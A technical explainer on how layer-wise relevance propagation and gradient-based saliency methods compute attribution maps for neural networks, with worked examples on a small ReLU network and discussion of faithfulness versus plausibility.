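# Layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient saliency: how they assign relevance, and how faithful their maps are

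## Attribution maps and what it means for one to be faithful

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and gradient saliency are two methods for explaining a single output of a trained neural network. Both trace the output back to one particular input, such as a photograph, and give every input feature a score. A feature can be a pixel, a word or one channel of a recording. The full set of scores for one output is an attribution map. Software often shows the map in colour over the input, and people then call it a heatmap or a saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman brought gradient saliency to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Bach, Binder and colleagues proposed LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015).

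People usually want such a map to find out whether a model gets its answers for the right reasons. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A map with high scores on the snow would have exposed this problem, while one with high scores on the animal would have looked better but hidden it.

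### A layered network and its logits

A neural network arranges simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights, adds up the products (often with a constant, the bias) and applies a fixed function to the sum. A ReLU network uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The ReLUs make the network behave differently depending on which units are on, whereas a stack of layers without them would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Everything the network learns is stored in its weights and biases, which are adjusted during training.

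The last layer of a classifier has no ReLU and produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Explanations usually start from the logit. In a related experiment, Simonyan and colleagues generated images that maximise a class score. They used the logit because a class's probability can be raised just by lowering the scores of other classes, while its logit concerns that class alone.

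This example uses a network small enough to work through by hand, with two inputs, two hidden units, two logits and no biases. For the input x = (2, 1), the network computes the following.

| Unit | Formula | Value at x = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(4 − 1) = 3 |
| h₂ | ReLU(−x₁ + 3x₂) | ReLU(−2 + 3) = 1 |
| logit A | 2h₁ − h₂ | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| logit B | −h₁ + 4h₂ | −3 + 4 = 1 |

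The network picks class A, and the softmax gives that class a probability of about 98%.

This calculation, from input to logits, is the forward pass. A backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse. It starts with a number at the output and computes a number for every unit from the numbers in the layer above. Training uses backward passes to compute derivatives, which measure how fast the error changes as each weight changes. Gradient saliency keeps the weights fixed and runs a backward pass from a logit to the input, which gives the derivative of that logit with respect to every input feature. It builds its map from these derivatives. LRP also runs backward from a logit to the input, but it computes relevance instead of derivatives. Relevance starts as the value of the logit, and a rule divides it, layer by layer, among the units below.

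### Sensitivity and contribution

The two methods differ even in a model with no hidden layers, such as the linear model y = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … . The weight wᵢ is the feature's sensitivity, or how much y changes when xᵢ increases by one. The product wᵢxᵢ is the feature's contribution, or how much it adds to the current value of y. The contributions add up to y, but the weights generally do not.

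Sensitivities and contributions can rank features in opposite orders. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. Suppose someone invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. The contributions are $105,000 and $10,000, so nearly all of the $115,000 came from the first. (The paper prints $1,000 for the second contribution, evidently a slip, since its total requires $10,000.) Both rankings are correct, and an investor would use the sensitivities to decide where to invest next and the contributions to explain where the money came from.

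Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the same contrast with a car detector. They match sensitivity to the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" and contribution to "what makes this image a car?" Gradient saliency grew out of the first question and layer-wise relevance propagation out of the second. Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear score and took the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel. Bach and colleagues set out to write the output as a sum of pixel terms, positive for evidence for the class and negative for evidence against it.

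Contribution also carries a hidden comparison. The product wᵢxᵢ measures a feature against the value zero, so a black pixel, if black is stored as 0, contributes nothing however large its weight. Other methods let the user choose a different reference input, such as an average example. (Many papers call this a "baseline", a word that also has the unrelated meaning of a method to beat.)

Koenen and Wright (2024) show how much these choices matter in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*. They trained a ReLU network on 2,000 simulated cases in which the outcome was X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise. Plain gradients gave X₁, X₂ and X₄ scores close to 1, whatever their values. Gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value, recovered what each variable had added to the outcome. X₂ averages 2, so its typical score was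 2 against a reference of zero, but it would be about 0 against a reference of the average case.

Koenen and Wright conclude that much of the disagreement among attribution methods comes from methods measuring different things, more than from some being better than others. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) likewise recommends comparing sensitivity maps and contribution maps separately. The usual labels for the two don't help much, because Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity "local" and contribution "global", while *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses the words the other way round.

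Differences in what the methods are meant to measure cannot explain all of the disagreement, though. LRP's several rules are all meant to measure contribution, yet they gave visibly different scores in Koenen and Wright's own simulation.

### Why there is usually no correct map

In a linear model, sensitivity and contribution can both be read off directly. With ReLU layers between the input and the logit, sensitivity keeps an exact meaning because the gradient exists at almost every input, but contribution does not. Wang and colleagues explain that a map of d features has d unknown scores and only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many maps add up to the right total.

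When Bach and colleagues introduced LRP, their central requirement was that the relevance in every layer add up to the output, but they warned that a division can satisfy it and still be meaningless. Their counterexample also applies to the last layer of the small network, where logit A is 6 − 1 = 5. The natural division gives h₁ a score of 6 and h₂ a score of −1. Dividing the 5 in proportion to absolute size, six parts to one, gives about 4.29 and 0.71. Both pairs add up to 5, but the second shows h₂ as support for class A even though h₂ lowered the logit.

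Choosing a division is harder when features interact. The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and setting either or both of them to 0 reduces the output to 0. No pair of scores correctly predicts all three drops. Scores of 1 and 1 correctly predict the effect of removing either input alone, but they predict a drop of 2 when both are removed, and the real drop is 1. Scores of ½ and ½ are correct for the joint removal but wrong for both single removals.

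Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this for five methods, including gradient × input and one of the LRP rules. The scores from these methods match the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly.

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) infer that asking which of two maps is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method makes its own assumptions about what importance means. That seems right about how to divide credit, but it doesn't make all maps equally informative. A map that would be the same whatever the model's weights were gives no information about what those weights compute, regardless of the method's assumptions.

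### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. When there is no correct map to compare against, checking whether a map makes sense measures its plausibility rather than its faithfulness. In the wolf example, the map on the animal is plausible but unfaithful, while the map on the snow is faithful, though a viewer might well dismiss it as a failure of the method.

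Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that an odd-looking heatmap may come from a sound method applied to a flawed model or from a flawed method applied to a sound one, and that the viewer can't tell which from the heatmap. A sensible-looking heatmap is no safer, since a flawed method can make a flawed model look sound.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the maps that several popular methods produced for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in an image and has no access to any classifier. Some of the maps looked much like the edge detector's output. A crisp outline of the object in an image is therefore poor evidence that a map depends on the network.

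Jacovi and Goldberg draw strict rules from this distinction. Tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They should not use human-provided labels either, since these show what the model ought to have used. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and do better at their task, even though the highlighting was unrelated to the model's reasoning.

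They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so for any method someone will eventually find an input where it misleads. Evaluations should therefore establish how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

This definition leaves open what a model's "reasoning" is, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a more precise version. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes under a stated family of interventions, and training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs those interventions create. This version can be checked, but it makes faithfulness relative to the interventions. In the two-input unit above, the scores 1 and 1 are perfectly faithful when either input is removed alone, but wrong by a factor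 of two when both are removed together.

In practice, researchers test for properties that a faithful map should have. In perturbation tests, they remove or alter the features with the highest or lowest scores and measure how much the model's output changes. In randomisation tests, they replace trained weights with random ones and check whether the map changes. In matrix analysis, they treat the backward pass as a chain of matrix multiplications and derive how much the upper layers can affect the map. In other tests, they build the data or the model themselves so that they know in advance which features matter.

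All of these tests are indirect, and none is an agreed standard. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with relevant metrics for evaluating explanations and sorted them into 41 groups. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with verdicts that can vary with the task and the model. Even one kind of test can give conflicting results. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, the ranking of methods changed with the values that replaced the deleted pixels.

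### Why these two methods serve as baselines

A baseline is a method that a new method must outperform to be worth using. Gradient saliency and LRP serve as baselines largely because they are old, easy to obtain and need little computation. A backward pass scores every feature at once. The obvious alternative, covering parts of the input one at a time and rerunning the network, can take hours for a single image, according to Ancona and colleagues.

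Standard deep-learning libraries already compute gradients for training. LRP takes more work because its rules have to suit the layers of the particular model, but Ancona and colleagues showed that one common rule can be implemented with a few lines of code that override the library's gradient. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) still recommends gradient maps for quick inspection and debugging, but holds that a claim about what the model relies on needs direct tests on altered inputs.

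Beating a baseline attribution method means more for some models and some variants of the method than for others. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports perturbation scores for gradient × input on three models of gene activity. The scores range from −0.600 to 0.268, where higher is more faithful, so this baseline is easier to beat on one model than on another. LRP is an even less consistent baseline, because the name covers rules that behave very differently when the weights are randomised.

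It also depends on what the comparison measures. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives a new variant of LRP that outperforms all its baselines on an image transformer, but the comparison measures localisation, which is roughly how much of the map falls on the object that the label names. Localisation is useful, but treating it as a measure of faithfulness breaks Jacovi and Goldberg's rule about human labels. A faithful map of the classifier that relied on the snow would have scored badly on localisation.

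## How gradient-based saliency methods compute a map

Gradient-based saliency methods all run a backward pass from a logit. The plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM use true derivatives, which they may multiply, average or combine. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation change the backward pass, so their scores are not derivatives of the logit.

### The plain gradient

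The plain gradient method gives feature i the score ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S(x) is the logit that the map explains. Simonyan and colleagues justify this by approximating the network near one image with a linear model, S(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w is the gradient at that image. In a ReLU network, the approximation is exact until a change in the input switches some unit on or off.

The backward pass starts with 1 at the chosen logit and 0 at all the others. At each layer, it multiplies these numbers by the weights and sums the products that reach each unit in the layer below. At a ReLU, it keeps the number if the unit was active in the forward pass and sets it to 0 otherwise.

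In the small network at x = (2, 1), both hidden units are on, and logit A weights them by 2 and −1. The derivative of A is therefore 2·2 + (−1)·(−1) = 5 with respect to x₁ and 2·(−1) + (−1)·3 = −5 with respect to x₂. The same steps give a gradient of (−6, 13) for B. A small increase in x₁ would raise A and lower B, while a small increase in x₂ would do the opposite.

### Gradient × input and completeness

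Gradient × input gives feature i the score xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. According to Ancona and colleagues, its original purpose was to make maps sharper, but it also turns a sensitivity into an estimate of contribution. For the small network it gives (10, −5) for A and (−12, 13) for B. These scores add up to 5 and 1, which are the two logits. (In a ReLU network, LRP-0 produces the same scores.)

A method satisfies completeness if its scores always add up to the change in the output between a reference input and the actual input. Other papers call this property conservation, summation-to-delta or efficiency. Gradient × input satisfies completeness here, with zero as the reference input, because the network has no biases. Doubling the input of such a network doubles every hidden unit and every logit, and any function that scales this way equals the sum of its gradient × input scores. Biases break the equality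 between a logit and the sum of its scores. If logit A had a bias of 3, it would be 8, but its scores would still be 10 and −5, which add up to 5.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A derivative measures the effect of a very small change, so a feature can matter a great deal even when its derivative is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, which is called saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is responsible for the whole output. Adebayo and colleagues list gradient × input as a possible remedy, but it doesn't help here because 2 × 0 is still 0.

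Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x. It then multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the saturated example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1, the full change in the output. Integrated gradients always satisfies completeness, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change.

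With a zero reference input, integrated gradients gives the same scores as gradient × input on the small network, because both hidden units stay on from (0, 0) to (2, 1) and the gradient is constant. The two methods give different scores when a unit switches on or off along the path. With (1, 3) as the reference input, h₁ is off for the first quarter of the path and on for the rest. The gradient of logit A is (1, −3) in the first quarter and (5, −5) afterwards, which averages to (4, −4.5). The inputs change by 1 and −2, and multiplying these changes by the average gradient gives scores of 4 and 9. The scores add up to 13, the rise in logit A from −8 to 5.

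The score of x₂ changes from −5 to 9 when only the reference input changes. Both scores are correct, because setting x₂ to 1 lowers logit A compared with setting it to 0 and raises it compared with setting it to 3. A reader can therefore learn little from an integrated-gradients map without knowing the reference input.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input that gives a near-zero score and contains no signal. For images they use black, and for text they set every word's vector to zero. The second condition is needed because a small, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope could also bring its elephant score to zero. An image of random noise would also meet both conditions, but they prefer black partly for appearance, because it can give cleaner edges in the map. With a black reference, black pixels in the image always score zero because they match it.

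Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to bring the scores' total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the approximation using completeness. If the scores don't add up to the change in the output, they need more points.

Completeness does not determine how to divide the total between features. Suppose the input moves from (1, 3) to (2, 1) one feature at a time. Changing x₁ first gives scores of 3 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, while changing x₂ first gives 5 for x₁ and 8 for x₂. Both pairs add up to 13, as do the scores of 4 and 9 from the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by symmetry, since it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role in the model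 and have the same values.

This argument rules out other single paths but not averages over several paths. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with an input of (1, 3) and a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit. Changing the features one at a time and averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective".

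DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference, but it needs one backward pass instead of dozens. Ancona and colleagues show that it keeps the ordinary backward pass except at the activation functions, where it replaces the derivative with the average slope between the two inputs. This slope is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. For the small network with the reference (1, 3), DeepLIFT again gives 4 and 9. Ancona and colleagues found that it approximates integrated gradients well in most cases, but not in recurrent networks that multiply units together.

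The shortcut also means that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that always produce the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two such networks, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). At the input (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network, but 2 and −1 for the second. This difference is a fault if the map is meant to show how the output depends on the input, but it may be acceptable if the map is meant to show the internal computation.

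### Shattered gradients and SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps of deep image classifiers tend to look speckled, with high scores scattered across the image. One explanation is that the gradient changes abruptly from one input to the next. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) computed the derivatives of untrained networks at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Each network took one number as input and had 200 ReLU units per layer. Neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives in networks with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the derivatives were hard to tell from white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

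The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output that pass only through active units. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the units in a layer and that two inputs share half of their active units. At each layer, a path that is active for one input then has a one-in-two chance of being active for the other. The correlation between the two gradients therefore falls as 1/2ᴸ for L layers, to about 0.001 after ten layers.

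The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output. It falls as (3/4)ᴸ, or roughly as 1/√L with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training.

These results apply to networks at the start of training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Two nearly identical photographs would also share far more than half of their active units. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give more direct evidence in *SmoothGrad*, using Inception v3, a trained image classifier. They moved in tiny steps from a photograph to a noisy copy that looked the same to a person. The network classified every image on the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values swung widely. This is only one example, but it shows that the problem can persist after training.

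Smilkov and colleagues propose averaging the swings away. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input n times, computes a map for each noisy copy and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

M is usually the plain gradient, though the same averaging works with integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. In the small network, noise doesn't change the gradient unless it switches a hidden unit on or off. If noise turned h₂ off in one copy out of ten, the gradient for those copies would be (4, −2), and the average for A would move from (5, −5) to (4.9, −4.7).

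As the number of noisy copies grows, SmoothGrad's average of plain gradients approaches the gradient of the logit averaged over the noisy inputs. The map therefore accurately describes a smoothed version of the model. It is less clear whether the map describes the original model better than the plain gradient does.

Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad's maps by eye. They recommend noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, they found SmoothGrad's maps more visually coherent than those of plain or integrated gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object rather than the background, which is evidence that the maps are plausible. They acknowledged that scattered pixels might really be central to how the network decides. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses SmoothGrad with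 similar settings, and still calls it uncertain whether the noise comes from the model or from the method.

### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

Image classifiers of this period were mostly convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small sets of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. Max-pooling layers then shrink the feature maps by keeping only the largest number in each small region.

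In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used DeconvNet to find which pattern in an image had activated a particular feature map, rather than to explain a class. DeconvNet keeps one activation in a hidden layer, sets the rest of that layer to zero and works back to the pixels. At each layer, it puts the signal back where the pooling maxima were, sets negative values to zero and applies the layer's filters in reverse. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is the same as the ordinary backward pass except at the ReLUs.

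In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) found that DeconvNet did not produce sharp, recognisable images from the higher layers of the network they had built without max-pooling. They introduced guided backpropagation, which combines the ReLU rules of DeconvNet and the plain gradient. In the table, z is the unit's input in the forward pass and R is the value it receives from the layer above in the backward pass.

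| Method | A ReLU passes R down if | Map for A at (2, 1) | Map for A at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | z > 0 | (5, −5) | (1, −3) |
| DeconvNet | R > 0 | (4, −2) | (4, −2) |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 | (4, −2) | (0, 0) |

At input (2, 1), the backward signal is 2 at h₁ and −1 at h₂. Guided backpropagation drops the −1 and multiplies the 2 by h₁'s weights, which gives 2 × (2, −1) = (4, −2). At (1, 3), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 8, so logit A is −8 and comes entirely from h₂. DeconvNet nevertheless blocks the signal at h₂ and passes it through h₁. Guided backpropagation blocks it at both units and returns a map of all zeros.

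DeconvNet gives the same map for both inputs because Zeiler and Fergus's rule doesn't depend on z. Sundararajan and colleagues misdescribe the rule as passing signals only through units that are on. In a network with max-pooling, the map still depends on the image through the recorded positions of the maxima. Springenberg and colleagues point out that without pooling, DeconvNet needs no input image.

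Springenberg and colleagues state that neither DeconvNet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient. Both methods drop negative signals to show what excites a unit rather than what suppresses it. This removes any influence through a hidden unit that lowers the logit, as h₂ does for class A. Negative values can still appear in the map, like the −2 for x₂, because no ReLU lies between the first layer's weights and the input. Wang and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they count it as a clear drawback that neither method can identify negative influence on the output. Guided backpropagation's maps are often the sharpest, yet they barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the trained weights.

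### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, noticed that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet each produced nearly identical maps for different classes. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" looked much like the map for "boxer". They designed Grad-CAM to show which region supports a particular class.

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, whose units still have positions in the image but respond to larger patterns such as parts of objects. It computes the derivative of the logit with respect to every number in every feature map. For each feature map Aᵏ it averages these derivatives over all positions, which gives a weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

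Grad-CAM = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose one feature map responds to cats and has a weight of 0.5 for "tiger cat", while another responds to dogs and has a weight of −0.3. A position where their activations are 4 and 1 scores 0.5·4 − 0.3·1 = 1.7. A position where they are 0 and 5 scores −1.5, which the final ReLU changes to 0, so the map doesn't show evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the ReLU because maps without it sometimes highlighted more than the target class.

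The derivatives are unchanged, but the map is coarse. For VGG, a common image classifier of the time, it has only 14 × 14 cells, and software has to enlarge it to the size of the image. It can show that the cat matters, but not whether the network relied on the cat's stripes or its ears.

Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the stretched Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The resulting maps show stripes and pointed ears on the cat alone, and Selvaraju and colleagues present the method as combining the strengths of both. All of the detail comes from guided backpropagation, which produced much the same map for the dog class, and Grad-CAM only selects which part of that map stays visible. The stripes are therefore weak evidence that the network used stripes to recognise a tiger cat.

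### How the display changes the map

How the scores are turned into a picture can matter as much as the method used to compute them. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so each pixel gets three scores, which have to be combined into one. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value, while Sundararajan and colleagues summed over the colour channels. A pixel with scores of 3, −3 and 0 would be bright in the first kind of map and blank in the second. Unlike taking the maximum, summing preserves the total of the scores.

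Taking absolute values removes the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. In the small network, the gradient (5, −5) becomes (5, 5), so the two inputs look interchangeable. Dropping the sign of a plain gradient can still be useful. Smilkov and colleagues explain that a ball detector may have a negative gradient on a dark ball against a bright background and a positive one on a white ball against a dark background, although both balls are evidence for the same class. They got clearer pictures from absolute values on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but found the sign informative on handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

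The sign is more informative for contribution scores. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, and showed positive scores in green and negative ones in red. The edges of the lesions scored positive and their interiors negative, so the network seemed to rely on the edges. A map of absolute values would have marked the whole lesion as important.

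Multiplying by the input puts features of the image into the map. Smilkov and colleagues warn that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in a gradient × input map even where the gradient has none. In one of their displays, Sundararajan and colleagues multiply the photograph by its integrated-gradients scores, so part of the display's sharpness comes from the photograph. When the reference input is black, the scores themselves already contain a factor of the pixel values.

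Scaling also changes what a viewer sees. A few pixels often have far higher gradients than the rest, and if they set the top of the colour scale, almost everything else turns black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the scores at the 99th percentile. Most software also stretches each map to a fixed range, so a map with tiny scores looks as strong as one with large scores. Adebayo and colleagues scaled their maps to run from −1 to 1. They accepted that this hides the total but doubted that it affects how people perceive the picture. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, object that such scaling discards useful information. In their figure, they keep the signs and print the sum of the raw scores under each map, so a reader can tell a confident prediction from one where almost nothing is left to explain.

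## How layer-wise relevance propagation computes a map

Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can satisfy. LRP starts from the logit and works backward through the layers. Each unit splits its relevance into messages, one for every unit that feeds into it, and a lower unit's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives. If each unit's messages add up to its relevance, the total stays the same from layer to layer. This property, called conservation, makes the input scores add up to the logit.

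The constraints don't determine how a unit should split its relevance. Each LRP rule splits it differently, so an LRP map depends on the choice of rule as well as on the network.

### LRP-0 on the small network

LRP-0 splits a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to the unit's sum. Let aⱼ be the value of unit j, wⱼₖ the weight from j to a unit k in the layer above, and zₖ the sum that k computes before its ReLU. Unit j then receives

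Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

In the lowest layer, aⱼ is the value of an input feature. The example below applies the rule to logit A of the small network at x = (2, 1).

| Unit and its relevance | Contributions to the unit's sum | Relevance passed down |
|---|---|---|
| logit A, 5 | h₁: 6, h₂: −1 | h₁: 6, h₂: −1 |
| h₁, 6 | x₁: 4, x₂: −1 | x₁: 8, x₂: −2 |
| h₂, −1 | x₁: −2, x₂: 3 | x₁: 2, x₂: −3 |
| Total at the input | | x₁: 10, x₂: −5 |

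Since x₁ lowers h₂ and h₂ lowers logit A, x₁ receives a positive score of 2 along this route. LRP-0 needs no special step for the ReLUs, because a unit that is off contributes nothing to the layer above and so receives no relevance.

### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

The map (10, −5) is also what gradient × input gives. To see why, write the relevance of each unit as its value times a factor, Rₖ = aₖcₖ, as Bermúdez Schettino (2022), in *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, does. A ReLU unit that is on has aₖ = zₖ, so zₖ cancels:

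Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · zₖcₖ = aⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖcₖ, summing over the units that are on

The factor for unit j is therefore cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖcₖ. The plain gradient passes from one layer to the next by the same rule. The factor at the logit is 1, because the logit's relevance equals its value. The factor at each input feature is therefore the derivative of the logit, and the feature's relevance is xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. The equality also holds with max-pooling, since both methods send everything to the largest input.

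On a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives gradient × input, including any noise in the gradient, although Bach and colleagues describe LRP as making no use of gradient information. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) credit this result to Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) and Ancona and colleagues, among others, and classify LRP-0 as a gradient-based method because of it.

The equality usually fails for other activation functions, because the gradient uses the function's slope while LRP-0 uses the ratio aₖ/zₖ. The tanh function levels off at 1, so at z = 2 its slope is 0.07 but the ratio is 0.48. LRP-0 therefore passes much more through a saturated unit than the gradient does. The equality also fails in networks that multiply units together, such as transformers, whose attention layers need their own rules.

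Whether biases are another exception depends on how the rule treats them. Bach and colleagues include the bias bₖ in zₖ, so the shares of the inputs add up to 1 − bₖ/zₖ. The bias absorbs the rest, or adds relevance if it has the opposite sign to zₖ. In the earlier example, where a bias of 3 raised logit A to 8, h₁ and h₂ receive 6 and −1, the bias absorbs the other 3, and the map is still (10, −5). With this treatment, LRP-0 still equals gradient × input but no longer conserves relevance.

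The formula in *EVO-LRP* (2025) leaves the bias out of the denominator, which conserves relevance but gives (16, −8), no longer equal to gradient × input. Bach and colleagues mention a third option, redistributing the bias's relevance over the unit's inputs. Splitting the 3 equally between h₁ and h₂ gives (9, −1), a third map for the same logit from what would be called the same rule in most papers.

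In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues therefore ask only that the scores add up approximately to the output. Sarpong and Commey's claim that LRP satisfies conservation by construction is too strong for most trained networks.

### Rules for contributions that cancel

LRP-0 becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. If a unit with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 100 and −99, its value is 1 and LRP-0 passes down relevances of 100 and −99. A slight change in the input can then change these scores greatly. The other common rules limit this amplification in different ways. In the table, w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and w⁻ is the weight if it is negative and 0 otherwise. The formulas assume that the values aⱼ are not negative, which is always true after a ReLU.

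| Rule | Fraction of Rₖ that unit j receives | Fractions for contributions of 100 and −99 | Map for A at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ | 100, −99 | (10, −5) |
| LRP-ε, with ε = 1 | aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε·sign(zₖ)) | 50, −49.5 | (5.83, −2.50) |
| LRP-γ, with γ = 1 | aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γw⁺ⱼₖ) / Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γw⁺ᵢₖ) | 1.98, −0.98 | (6.46, −1.46) |
| αβ, with α = 2 and β = 1 | α·aⱼw⁺ⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢw⁺ᵢₖ − β·aⱼw⁻ⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢw⁻ᵢₖ | 2, −1 | (25, −20) |
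| Positive-only | aⱼw⁺ⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢw⁺ᵢₖ | 1, 0 | (5, 0) |

**LRP-ε** adds a term to the denominator to keep it away from zero, and this term absorbs relevance. In the small network, total relevance falls from 5 at the logit to 4.17 in the hidden layer and 3.33 at the input. The loss is greatest at units whose contributions nearly cancel, which is why the rule reduces noise. Bach and colleagues point out that a very large ε absorbs all the relevance. They did not use ε for their maps of handwritten digits because it absorbed relevance, especially when they explained a class other than the digit shown.

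The size of ε matters only relative to the sums it is added to. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses 0.001, while *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses 1. The sign of ε matters too. A tutorial from TU Berlin prints a general rule that adds ε to the sum, so a sum of −0.25 and an ε of 0.25 would make the denominator zero. Bermúdez Schettino found that a positive ε alone didn't always make the computation stable, and that the same code could produce a valid heatmap for one image and fail on another.

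**LRP-γ** multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. With γ = 1, the contributions of h₁ and h₂ to logit A become 12 and −1 instead of 6 and −1. They receive 12/11 and −1/11 of the logit's relevance of 5, or about 5.45 and −0.45. One layer down, the contributions of x₁ and x₂ become 8 and −1 for h₁, and −2 and 6 for h₂. x₁ receives 6.23 from h₁ and 0.23 from h₂, while x₂ receives −0.78 and −0.68. The totals are 6.46 for x₁ and −1.46 for x₂, which add up to 5. As γ grows, the rule approaches the positive-only rule.

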